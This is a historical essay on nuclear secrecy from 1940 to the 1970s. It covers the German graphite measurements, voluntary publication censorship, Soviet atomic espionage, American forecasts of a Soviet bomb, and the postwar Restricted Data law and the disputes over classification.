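Weart's largest claim for the censorship is that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if Columbia had published its figure for neutron absorption in carbon. German physicists wrongly concluded that the carbon in graphite absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments in several countries, likewise attributes the German decision to a faulty measurement.

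Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made that measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941. They packed bricks of Siemens graphite into a sphere and measured how far neutrons spread through it before the graphite absorbed them. A shorter distance means stronger absorption. To separate the effect of carbon from that of impurities, they burned some of the graphite, measured absorption in the ash and subtracted it. They put the likelihood that a carbon nucleus will absorb a neutron at 7.5 millibarns, with an uncertainty of 1. Fermi's unpublished figure was 3.0. Their colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that a reactor could not multiply neutrons if carbon's value was above 7.8, and Bothe concluded that graphite would work only with enriched uranium.

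British experience supports Weart. Halban and Kowarski, who had escaped from France to Cambridge, overestimated how much carbon absorbs neutrons, like Bothe. Allied physicists eventually checked their figure against Fermi's, a comparison Bothe could not make.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) disputes Weart's claim. Park, Herzele and Koeth translated the German reports and recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Much of the story about Bothe's blunder comes from Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, who said in 1967 that air between the blocks had spoiled the experiment. Before the 2024 paper, the historian Mark Walker had shown that Heisenberg's claims should not be accepted uncritically. Park and colleagues calculate that even 1% air would have more than doubled the absorption, which does not fit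 Bothe's data. Bothe did use a wrong published value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which made his results about 20% too high, but Fermi used the same value.

| Absorption, in millibarns | Wartime figure | Recalculated by Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite (Bothe and Jensen, 1941) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Early American commercial graphite (Fermi, 1942) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Graphite made for the first reactor (Fermi, 1942) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
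| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Bothe), 3.0 and later 4.9 (Fermi) | 3.2 |

The Siemens graphite was therefore worse than any Fermi considered. It contained a trace of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Bothe missed this because some of the boron escapes when graphite burns, and because a colleague's analysis of another sample had found none. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen reported the boron in April 1941, three months after the experiment. In its February 1942 report on the uranium work, the German Army acknowledged the boron but still ruled out graphite because it judged that nobody could make purer carbon in practice. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940. Coke was also scarce because steelmakers needed it, and after the defeats of December 1941 the Army would support only research with a near-term application. Park and colleagues conclude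 that Germany rejected graphite for sound practical reasons.

They also show that the Americans came close to doing the same. Fermi burned graphite two weeks before Bothe did and was equally puzzled by the missing boron. Szilard guessed, much as Hanle did, that the boron was escaping, but the graphite manufacturer's physicist disagreed. Fermi's figure of 3.0 was too low for the commercial graphite he used, and was close to the true value for pure carbon only because of errors in his method. American physicists became confident about graphite in 1942, after they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania.

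This evidence shows that one careless experiment was not the reason Germany failed to build a reactor. It shows less clearly what would have happened if Fermi's figure had been published. Bothe reported more than a year before the Army's review, when German leaders still expected a short war. A low American figure could have persuaded German physicists in 1940 that carbon was worth pursuing, and led them to look for purer carbon while the Army was still willing to pay. The shortage of coke for steel would not have stopped them by itself, since the Americans needed only about 250 tons of graphite and German shortfalls of coal and oil ran to tens of millions of tons. Purity was the harder problem. In 1947 a Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940, but this would not have been enough for a reactor.

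Heisenberg had predicted from theory in 1939 that carbon's absorption cross section was about 3 millibarns, but Bothe's measurement persuaded German physicists that he was wrong. Fermi's paper would have given them a strong reason to recheck, so withholding it probably prolonged their mistake. It is much more doubtful that a recheck in 1941 would have led to a working reactor. The secrecy also hurt the Allies, because British physicists followed the French exiles in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

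### What the silence gave away

The censorship was public. TIME reported during the war that the National Academy and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice. A reader could learn that American scientists were keeping military secrets, but not which ones.

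In 1940 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron, and reported it in the *Physical Review*. No American responded. The American physicist Herbert York later wrote that the lack of response helped convince the Russians that the United States had a big secret project. In 1942 Flerov searched the journals for recent work on fission and, according to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years. He concluded that all three must be working on a bomb.

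Most Soviet nuclear physicists had moved to other war work in 1941, and Flerov had failed to persuade his colleagues or officials to resume research. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. It is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference, according to a New York Review of Books review of the historian David Holloway's account of the Soviet bomb. Soviet spies were also sending reports by then.

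Flerov was right about the secret project, but censorship only partly explained the missing papers. Smyth noted that Breit's subcommittee had almost stopped receiving papers because most American physicists had gone into war work. Breit had tried to keep the word uranium out of sight. To hide the project as well, physicists would have had to keep publishing harmless fission papers, and by 1942 few were free to write them.

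## Soviet espionage and whom atomic secrecy kept out, 1941 to 1952

Breit's subcommittee depended on the goodwill of authors and editors, but the government's uranium research soon ran under stricter rules. In June 1940 the Advisory Committee on Uranium became part of a new National Defense Research Committee, which worked mainly for the Army and Navy and adopted their security regulations. It had to classify sensitive papers, obtain a clearance for every employee and practise compartmentalisation, which means telling people only what they need to know for their work. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, the need for secrecy was an important reason for handing the project to the Army in 1942. The project's leaders wanted to keep Germany from learning about the bomb and speeding up its own work, and to surprise the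 enemy with the weapon.

### Compartments, vetting and censorship

General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, let nobody travel between its sites without his permission. Most employees could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. The project had eleven branch intelligence offices between New York and Pasadena, and security officers read mail and listened to telephone calls. They investigated more than 1,500 leaks, most of them careless talk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. In 1943, agents looked into several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

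Scientists resented compartmentalization, which limited each person to the information their own work required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, insisted on weekly colloquia because he thought the hard problems needed open discussion. The Atomic Heritage Foundation describes this as an exception for senior scientists that applied only inside the laboratory.

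Groves also put speed ahead of vetting. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Three weeks later Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance because the project could not do without him. Groves also accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted the British scientists who joined the project. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a refugee who had been an active Communist in Germany. Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that Groves's security forces, despite all their snooping, did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos.

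### What the spies passed on

The first important leak came from London. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists, code-named MAUD, concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on their report. It reached Moscow in October, the same month Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief organiser of war research, briefed the president on it. Cathcart (1994), in *Fear and loathing in the Soviet nuclear cellar*, lists two other British sources: the diplomat Donald Maclean and Alan Nunn May, a physicist working on the project in Canada.

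Fuchs was the most valuable source. He began spying in Britain in 1941, moved to the United States at the end of 1943 to work on separating uranium isotopes, and reached Los Alamos in 1944. From there he warned the Soviets that plutonium would not work in the simplest kind of bomb, a gun that fires one piece of fissionable material into another. Plutonium made in a reactor undergoes so much spontaneous fission that stray neutrons would start the chain reaction before the pieces had come together, and the bomb would fizzle. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure, so this problem was entirely new to them. The solution was implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. In September, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, he reported how fast the Americans were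 producing uranium-235 and plutonium.

Theodore Hall, at 19 the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, independently described the same bomb and several ways of purifying plutonium. David Greenglass, an Army machinist there, supplied rough sketches of the moulds for the explosives. George Koval, an American-born officer of Soviet military intelligence, worked as a radiation safety officer at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, and at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that made polonium for the device that starts the chain reaction. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project*, a 2019 report in The Moscow Times, describes how the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, about seventy years later. It is still unclear what he handed over.

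*Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of extracts from a history of the hydrogen bomb, mentions a batch of about 3,000 pages of espionage material that Kurchatov reviewed after an earlier large collection. A physicist who joined the secret police's atomic department after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes.

### How Beria and Kurchatov used it

Moscow did nothing with the British report for nearly a year. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway gives two reasons: a weapon that was years away was not a priority while German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that such good information was a trap. On 28 September 1942, after other reports of German work on a bomb had arrived, Stalin signed an order to investigate whether a uranium bomb was possible.

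Kurchatov, who became the project's scientific head, saw the British report that autumn. He wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and that the report was clearly the work of very good physicists. He could not tell his colleagues about it. When he steered them towards a promising line of research, some credited his scientific intuition, while others assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem.

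After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's top priority. Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly and had a description of it. They could not be sure that Fuchs was reliable, so Khariton's team checked everything for itself, according to The New York Review of Books. The bomb they tested on 29 August 1949 had a yield of about 20 kilotons. The team had learned from espionage which design would work, but still had to do the calculations and experiments needed to build it.

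Soviet physicists had also found some of the most important facts on their own. In 1941, before the British report reached Moscow, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. They used a method that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, had published in a Cambridge journal. Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish it. He and Otto Frisch used the same method to make the estimate that prompted Britain to set up the MAUD committee. His paper is a better example than the neptunium letter of open publication helping a foreign bomb project, although the German invasion stopped Khariton and Zeldovich before they could do much with their result.

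The Soviet hydrogen bomb program allows a rough comparison, based on only two groups, of research with and without stolen information. In 1948 Fuchs passed on ideas about such a weapon that Los Alamos had been considering two years earlier. Zeldovich's group received them, but a second group under Igor Tamm did not. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. The American ideas turned out to be misleading and were of little use in this case.

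### Time saved, and time spent finding uranium

The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reported Holloway's view that espionage cut "months or even years" from the Soviet programme. He reasons that the Soviet Union already had a strong community of physicists, who could use the intelligence and would have built a bomb more slowly without it. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to quantify because the Soviets redid the work. He adds that most of the effort in making a bomb goes into producing the fissionable material, and that the Soviets had to solve most of that problem themselves.

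The stolen implosion design saved the Soviet Union perhaps two to four years at most. A uranium bomb can use the simple gun method, but the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Without any knowledge of implosion, Soviet designers could probably have built a gun bomb within a year or two of that date. The design saved less time if they would have worked out implosion themselves in the meantime. This estimate excludes what spies reported about reactors and enrichment. A biography of Melita Norwood, a British secretary who passed on technical papers, credits her alone with saving five years. History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* calls the book controversial, and a figure that large is hard to reconcile with what the Soviets could do without her.

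A shortage of uranium delayed the Soviet project more than a lack of knowledge did. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would get enough ore. A search of defeated Germany turned up a hidden store of 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov said saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That find may have helped the project as much as a good part of the espionage did. The Soviets did not find large deposits in eastern Germany until 1946. Holloway says that by 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

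Problems with plutonium production caused further delay, closing the first production reactor for a year. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947, so the test that astonished American officials in 1949 was two years late by the Soviet schedule.

### American forecasts of a Soviet bomb

Bush and his deputy, James Conant, made one of the earliest and best forecasts. On 30 September 1944 they told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up with the United States in three or four years. Most later forecasts allowed more time. The table draws on *How Long Until Armageddon?* by the historian Michael Gordin and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

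| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviets would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September to November 1945 | 7–10 years at a peacetime pace; then 5–20 years; then 15–20 years if they worked in complete secrecy |
| Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| Arthur Compton, wartime head of the Chicago laboratory | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
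| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

CIA analysts repeated the last of these forecasts five days before the Soviet test. Burr found in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that they made the same forecast again on 20 September, three weeks after the test.

Gordin noticed that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a later date for the first Soviet bomb. Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust had quietly bought 97% of the world's known uranium, and he thought the metal was rare. Most outsiders didn't know about the trust, so they left it out of their estimates and came closer to the truth. Uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it. Stalin could also use forced labour to mine ore too poor to be worth extracting in the United States, as *Rare photos of the Soviet bomb project*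 (2012) points out. But access to secrets cannot be the whole explanation, since Bush and Conant knew nearly everything Groves did.

The CIA made the same mistake about uranium and held to it despite good evidence. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure is useful for turning uranium ore into metal, and the analysts calculated that the shipments could support 60 tons of uranium a month. They decided that this much uranium was impossible because prewar geological surveys showed too little ore.

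The analysts also believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. Steury found this view in a CIA report of July 1950, almost six months after Fuchs had confessed.

### Congress, Truman and the workers

Most members of Congress knew less about the bomb than Beria did. The Army first paid for it with money Congress had voted for other purposes. By 1944 that money was no longer enough, so Stimson and Bush privately approached congressional leaders. The reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, says that seven or eight legislators knew what the $800 million was for when they put it into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". She looked through the floor debates and found no questions about it.

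Other members of Congress knew a little. Patterson (1945), the Under Secretary of War, wrote in a memorandum that officials had mentioned the project in general terms to a House subcommittee in secret session, and that legislators had heard a good deal from constituents. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who travelled the country looking for military waste, became suspicious when the Army would not let him visit Oak Ridge. He was finally admitted in 1945.

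Harry Truman was also suspicious of the project when, as a senator, he led an inquiry into wasteful war spending, but he stopped asking about it when Stimson told him it was secret. Roosevelt did not tell him about the bomb even after he became vice president in January 1945. Groves said in an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project that, as far as he knew, Truman learned of it only on becoming president that April. By then Stalin had been funding his own atomic research for two and a half years, prompted partly by the stolen British report.

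About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and most of them learned what they had been making when the public did, after Hiroshima. This secrecy made some sense, since a careless remark could have reached Germany. But it also meant that almost no elected official could ask whether the bomb was worth its cost or how the United States should use it.

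### Britain's exclusion

Britain had shown in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, but lacked the resources to build one during the war. It reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every Manhattan Project site, according to the Department of Energy (2010). Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement at Quebec in 1943 to share the work, and in 1944 they agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. Few people in Washington knew of either agreement, and keeping them secret from Congress helped to shut Britain out. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the exchange of weapons information with every foreign country. Brien McMahon, the senator who sponsored it, later said he would have treated Britain differently if he had known about the wartime promises.

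In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build their own atomic bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. He and other returning scientists reconstructed much of the American plutonium bomb from memory, with help from Fuchs, who was by then at Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell. Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, more than three years after the Soviet Union tested its first.

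British scientists had helped to design the weapon, yet Britain still needed almost six years to make its own, mostly because it had to build reactors and a plutonium plant with little money. If knowledge of the design had been the main obstacle, Britain should have been quicker than the Soviet Union.

### Did secrecy stop Germany, Japan and later countries?

Groves's system was designed above all to keep Germany from learning about the atomic work, and it succeeded. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Wellerstein examined secret British recordings of ten captured German scientists. Two days before Hiroshima was bombed, Walther Gerlach, who had administered the German research, said they had known "absolutely nothing" useful about enemy work on uranium. When the scientists heard about the attack, Heisenberg at first thought the bomb had nothing to do with uranium.

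In February 1945, German intelligence eventually sent questions about American nuclear work to a radio station that it believed belonged to one of its own agents but that the FBI was running. It asked where the Americans made heavy water and how their laboratories protected workers from neutrons. Nothing in the questions suggested that the Germans knew of the huge graphite reactors already operating at Hanford, Washington.

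This is the strongest evidence that the secrecy worked, but German failings also contributed. Allied counterintelligence had penetrated Germany's spy networks, and German physicists were so sure they were ahead that they saw little reason to check. They overlooked the silence in the journals that had alerted Flerov. News of a vast American project might have persuaded Germany's leaders to spend more, but they would still have lacked the time and materials to catch up.

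Much less is known about Japan. Wellerstein found very little published work on what any Axis country had learned about the bomb.

The case for keeping atomic secrets from countries that sought a bomb after the war is that secrecy could make a bomb slower and more expensive to build, even if it could not prevent one. According to Wellerstein, better-informed generals such as Groves thought that anyone could study nature, but that a newcomer would also have to reinvent many industrial tricks, and written instructions would save time and money. Gordin notes that no country has yet built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, which fits the generals' argument. It fits equally well with the view that building the factories is what takes the time. The British experience favours the second explanation, although it is little guide to poorer countries with fewer trained scientists.

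### What Venona and the Soviet archives changed

Much of what historians know about the spies comes from Venona, an American project to decrypt Soviet intelligence telegrams. Soviet clerks had reused key pages meant to be used only once, which let Army codebreakers break the encryption. The telegrams led investigators to Fuchs in 1949 and to Hall soon afterwards. Fuchs confessed, but Hall did not, and the government never charged him because it had no other evidence against him.

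The government kept Venona secret until 1995. It had executed Greenglass's sister and brother-in-law, Ethel and Julius Rosenberg, in 1953, and for more than forty years Americans argued over their guilt without seeing the telegrams that identified Julius as a Soviet agent. Moscow had learned of the decryption in the late 1940s from William Weisband, an Army linguist, and Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviets.

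Documents from the Soviet archives showed that the intelligence was richer than most people had supposed and that Kurchatov had relied on it heavily. They also confirmed how much his physicists had done themselves, and how much the project's pace had depended on ore and reactors. Holloway published his history before Russia released most of these documents, and he told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that they would change some details but not the fundamental story.

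The Soviet authorities had dismissed talk of atomic spies as imperialist propaganda, and many of the scientists who built the first Soviet bomb believed they had designed it without help. They learned only around the end of the Soviet Union that it was a copy and that Khariton had always known this, which some of them found painful.

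## Postwar classification and its critics, 1945 to 1997

When the war ended in August 1945, the Manhattan Project had an enormous system of secrecy but no peacetime law designed to support it. Thousands of people who knew some of its secrets were about to go home. Groves could threaten talkative employees with the Espionage Act of 1917, but Congress had written that law with spies in mind, and it gave little guidance to a chemist who wanted to return to a university and lecture on plutonium.

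### The Smyth Report as a boundary

Officials had been planning for this moment since early 1944. According to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), they expected that releasing some information would make it easier to keep the rest secret. Groves commissioned Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write the official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. The War Department released it three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

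The book, soon known as the *Smyth Report* (1945), opens with two different reasons for publishing it. Smyth wrote that citizens needed to be informed to set policy wisely, and that scientists and engineers could explain the bomb to them. Groves wrote that the book contained everything that could safely be released, and warned of severe penalties for anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission. People leaving the project could discuss only what the book contained.

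*Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how Groves and Conant chose what to leave out of the report. They let Smyth keep the basic nuclear physics but cut the engineering of the weapon, including implosion. They also cut the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, which an ordinary scientist could hardly have repeated without scarce materials. The report gave only two paragraphs to Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources. They also asked Smyth to name more people, because Groves feared that scientists who felt overlooked would give away secrets while claiming credit.

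The cuts protected industrial know-how but also misled the public. In *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of reviews of Wellerstein's later book on nuclear secrecy, Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry point out that a report full of physics encouraged people to think the bomb depended on a hidden scientific "secret". Politicians soon promised to guard this secret.

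### Tolman's rules for declassification

Scientists and contractors still wanted to publish their wartime work. In November 1945 Groves asked Richard Tolman, his scientific adviser, to draft a policy. Tolman's committee, which included Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Urey, sorted the project's subjects into three groups: those to release at once, those whose release would help the country's welfare and long-term security, and those to keep secret. A laboratory director would propose a document for release. A reviewer who knew the subject would compare it with the committee's guide, check that it revealed no patentable invention and send a recommendation to the project's declassification office.

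The committee's members were not convinced that concealing scientific information could "in any long term contribute to the national security", though they accepted that some concealment was inevitable for the time being. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who helped run the system, quoted their report in Physics Today (Manley, 1950). The committee's own reports remained classified until the 1970s (FAS, *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online*).

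By the end of 1946 the reviewers had released about 500 documents, out of hundreds of thousands. Many outside scientists thought this trivial, although OSTI credits the reviewers with preparing careful guides for a difficult job. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the project in January 1947, kept the review procedure. In August 1948 it opened most of physics and biology to unclassified research, but not fission, weapons or the properties of elements heavier than thorium, so university scientists still could not do open research on uranium.

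### How long could a secret last?

Some of the project's scientists had warned before Hiroshima that secrecy would fail. In June 1945 James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, chaired a committee at the Chicago laboratory whose members included Szilard and Seaborg. Officials classified its report as top secret. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, summarises the committee's view that the ideas behind the bomb could not be kept secret and that many countries could build one if they had the fissionable material. The committee therefore favoured controlling the material, which required an international agreement.

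In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider sharing the technology with other countries, including the Soviet Union, as a basis for international control. Churchill angrily refused. In an open letter to the United Nations in June 1950, Bohr argued for an "open world". He reasoned that as long as governments could hide their laboratories, each would suspect the others and arm itself, and none would trust a treaty. If people and information could cross borders freely, a weapons programme would be hard to conceal. He thought the United States should propose this because it had the most to share.

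The obvious objection was that Stalin's rule depended on a closed country, and that his spies had already obtained much of what Bohr wanted to offer. Rindzevičiūtė thinks it very unlikely that the Soviet Union would have accepted international control in the 1940s. Lebovic and Mistry complain that Wellerstein dismisses the possibility too quickly. Bohr explained well why secrecy feeds an arms race, but he never had a convincing way to get Stalin to open his borders.

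The best official argument for secrecy was that it delayed other countries' work on atomic weapons. A State Department committee prepared the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) for negotiations at the United Nations. The report estimated that disclosing the information those talks would require might save as much as a year for a country with the industry, scientists and raw materials to build atomic weapons within five years. That was a good reason to withhold technical details during a negotiation, but a much weaker one for withholding them for decades.

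### From the May-Johnson bill to the 1946 act

In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. It would have given a part-time commission, on which military officers could serve, sweeping power over atomic research and let it seek long prison sentences for security breaches. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill at first because they wanted to end the uncertainty. Younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were furious. May's committee had held only one day of hearings, and the scientists went to Washington to demand more. Szilard, who later called the SECRET stamp the most powerful weapon ever invented, testified against the bill. He had spent 1939 trying to persuade physicists to withhold their results, but he now blamed compartmentalisation for delaying the bomb.

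The bill lost Truman's support, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement on 20 December. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) traces the history of the new bill's section on information and includes a study by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian. In McMahon's first draft, the section was called "Dissemination of Information" and would have left basic science free, including any result a laboratory could achieve, and let the new commission restrict only the techniques for achieving it.

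Early in 1946 the public learned of Soviet atomic espionage in Canada. Robert Patterson, by then Secretary of War, told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not clearly cover military information that private citizens discovered for themselves. In April the committee renamed the section "Control of Information" and dropped the distinction between science and technique. Its members knew this protection would weaken, and wrote in their report that "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over."

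Many in the House wanted a harsher bill, and a motion to send this one back to committee failed by only nine votes. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It put civilians in charge of atomic energy, as the scientists had wanted, and barred sharing atomic information even with Britain. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, calls it the first American statute to establish a programme for restricting the spread of information.

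### Restricted Data, clause by clause

The definition of Restricted Data in the 1946 act is a single sentence, and each part of it matters.

- **"All data".** Congress did not limit the category to data that the government owned or had paid for. Nor did it mention private research.
- **"The manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons".** This is the part most people would expect.
- **"The production of fissionable material".** This covered enriching uranium and making plutonium, and with them a good deal of chemistry and engineering.
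- **"The use of fissionable material in the production of power".** This brought civilian power stations under the same rule as bombs.
- **The exception.** The category left out anything that the AEC decided it could publish without harming "the common defense and security".

The exception reversed the procedure used elsewhere in government, where a document was secret only if an official decided to classify it. Atomic information in these areas was secret from the start, and an official had to decide to release it. An official who released too much might face a congressional inquiry, while one who released too little seldom had to explain why.

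By 1953 companies that wanted to build reactors were complaining about classification. J. G. Beckerly, the AEC's director of classification, told Congress that reactor information was "born" classified, and defended this partly by noting that reactors can make material for bombs. He also said there was no point in withholding what other countries had already published. Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of New York lawyers, used the phrase "born secret" and proposed that atomic data instead be "born free" unless they concerned weapons or the AEC found a positive reason to withhold them.

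The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies see some Restricted Data if they obeyed the AEC's security rules, and allowed limited sharing with allies. The AEC and the Defense Department could also agree to move information about the military use of weapons into the ordinary classification system. But Congress left the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged and set penalties up to death for disclosing it with intent to injure the United States. In 1956 an official panel under Robert McKinney recommended applying the born-classified rule only to weapons, but Congress held hearings and kept the rule.

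### Did the law cover private ideas?

Neither act contains the words "born secret". The AEC read the definition as covering a private citizen's own ideas, and avoided a test of that reading for more than twenty years.

In 1947 the Attorney General told the AEC that Congress had probably meant the definition to cover private work. He suggested adding words such as "whatever the source or origin" to make this clear, but Congress did not do so. Through the 1950s the AEC controlled private research through contracts, so it rarely had to rely on the definition alone.

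In 1960 several American companies asked to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, so a ban would have put American companies at a disadvantage. But a cheap centrifuge plant would also be easy to hide, which might help other countries make bombs. The AEC extended its security rules to companies working on centrifuges, even those that did not want government data. In 1964 its staff drafted a general rule for "any person", including people who had never worked on a government atomic project.

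Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, objected in 1965 that Congress would have said so if it had meant to take such a drastic step. He also pointed to a section that let the AEC make rules to protect Restricted Data received through activities the act authorised, which suggested that the AEC's power stopped there. Franklin Parks, the AEC's lawyer, answered that Congress had written the law in 1946 amid great fear of losing "the secret of the bomb". He described the mood of 1946 fairly but did not identify a clause that settled the question. The Justice Department eventually accepted the rule after the AEC agreed to remove its references to criminal penalties.

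When the AEC published the proposal in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called its legal basis fragile, and both the Association and the American Civil Liberties Union said it violated the constitutional protection of free speech. The AEC's staff then found that narrower definitions answered the complaint about vagueness but could let secrets escape. The commissioners sent the rule back for more legal advice in January 1969 and never issued it. Later that year a Michigan company, KMS Industries, told the AEC that it was trying to produce fusion with lasers, research that was also relevant to hydrogen bombs. The AEC went back to negotiating contracts. The government first asked a court to stop a magazine from publishing an article of this kind in 1979.

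### Burned magazines and a closed debate

In early 1950 Hans Bethe wrote an article for *Scientific American* opposing the hydrogen bomb and explaining the fusion reactions that might power it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) demanded cuts after printing had begun. The magazine stopped the presses, and an AEC officer supervised the burning of 3,000 copies. Gerard Piel, the publisher, protested that the technical facts had already been published elsewhere. The article appeared in April with the cuts.

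The AEC could have replied that because Bethe had worked at Los Alamos, his repeating a public fact would confirm it. A federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning in 1975, when it held that readers discount rumours but believe someone in a position to know. Bethe also thought some secrets needed protecting. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) quotes his view that the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no secrets, but that with the hydrogen bomb "we have a real secret to protect". Even so, burning the magazines drew attention to the passages that the AEC wanted readers to ignore.

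The government had by then decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, after the first Soviet test, an advisory committee under Oppenheimer secretly recommended against a crash programme, on technical and moral grounds. The public found out about the dispute in November because Senator Johnson, co-sponsor of the May-Johnson bill, mentioned the weapon on television while complaining about loose security. Truman approved the work on 31 January 1950.

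Wellerstein thinks that once people knew a hydrogen bomb might be possible, Truman could hardly have refused to pursue it. Secrecy may therefore not explain that decision, and publicity may have hurt the committee's cause. Secrecy did keep the committee's arguments from the public until the 1970s, so Americans heard that a bigger bomb was possible without hearing why most of the government's scientific advisers thought building it would be a mistake.

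In 1954 the AEC held a closed hearing on the security clearance of Oppenheimer, who had chaired the committee, and the charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. His lawyers had no clearance, so they could not see some of the documents the other side used. The commissioners voted four to one against him, with Smyth dissenting. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022 because the process had been flawed. Secrecy was not the only reason he lost his clearance, since his old Communist associations were also at issue and he had lied to security officers about one contact. But after 1954, scientists who gave unwelcome advice in confidence had reason to fear that it would later count against them.

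Officials used secrecy about radiation experiments to protect themselves. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors connected with the Manhattan Project injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body handles it. In April 1947 an AEC official ordered that documents about human experiments stay secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Most Americans heard about the injections only in 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients in the *Albuquerque Tribune*. A presidential advisory committee confirmed in 1995 that officials had kept some of this work secret to avoid embarrassment and legal claims.

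### Official reviews, 1970 to 1997

In 1970 a Defense Department task force of scientists, chaired by the physicist Frederick Seitz, concluded that the department could probably cut its scientific and technical classification by as much as 90 per cent. It thought that classified technical information was unlikely to stay secret for five years, and that other countries might have it within one. It suggested that the United States might gain more than it lost from complete openness, but judged such openness impractical.

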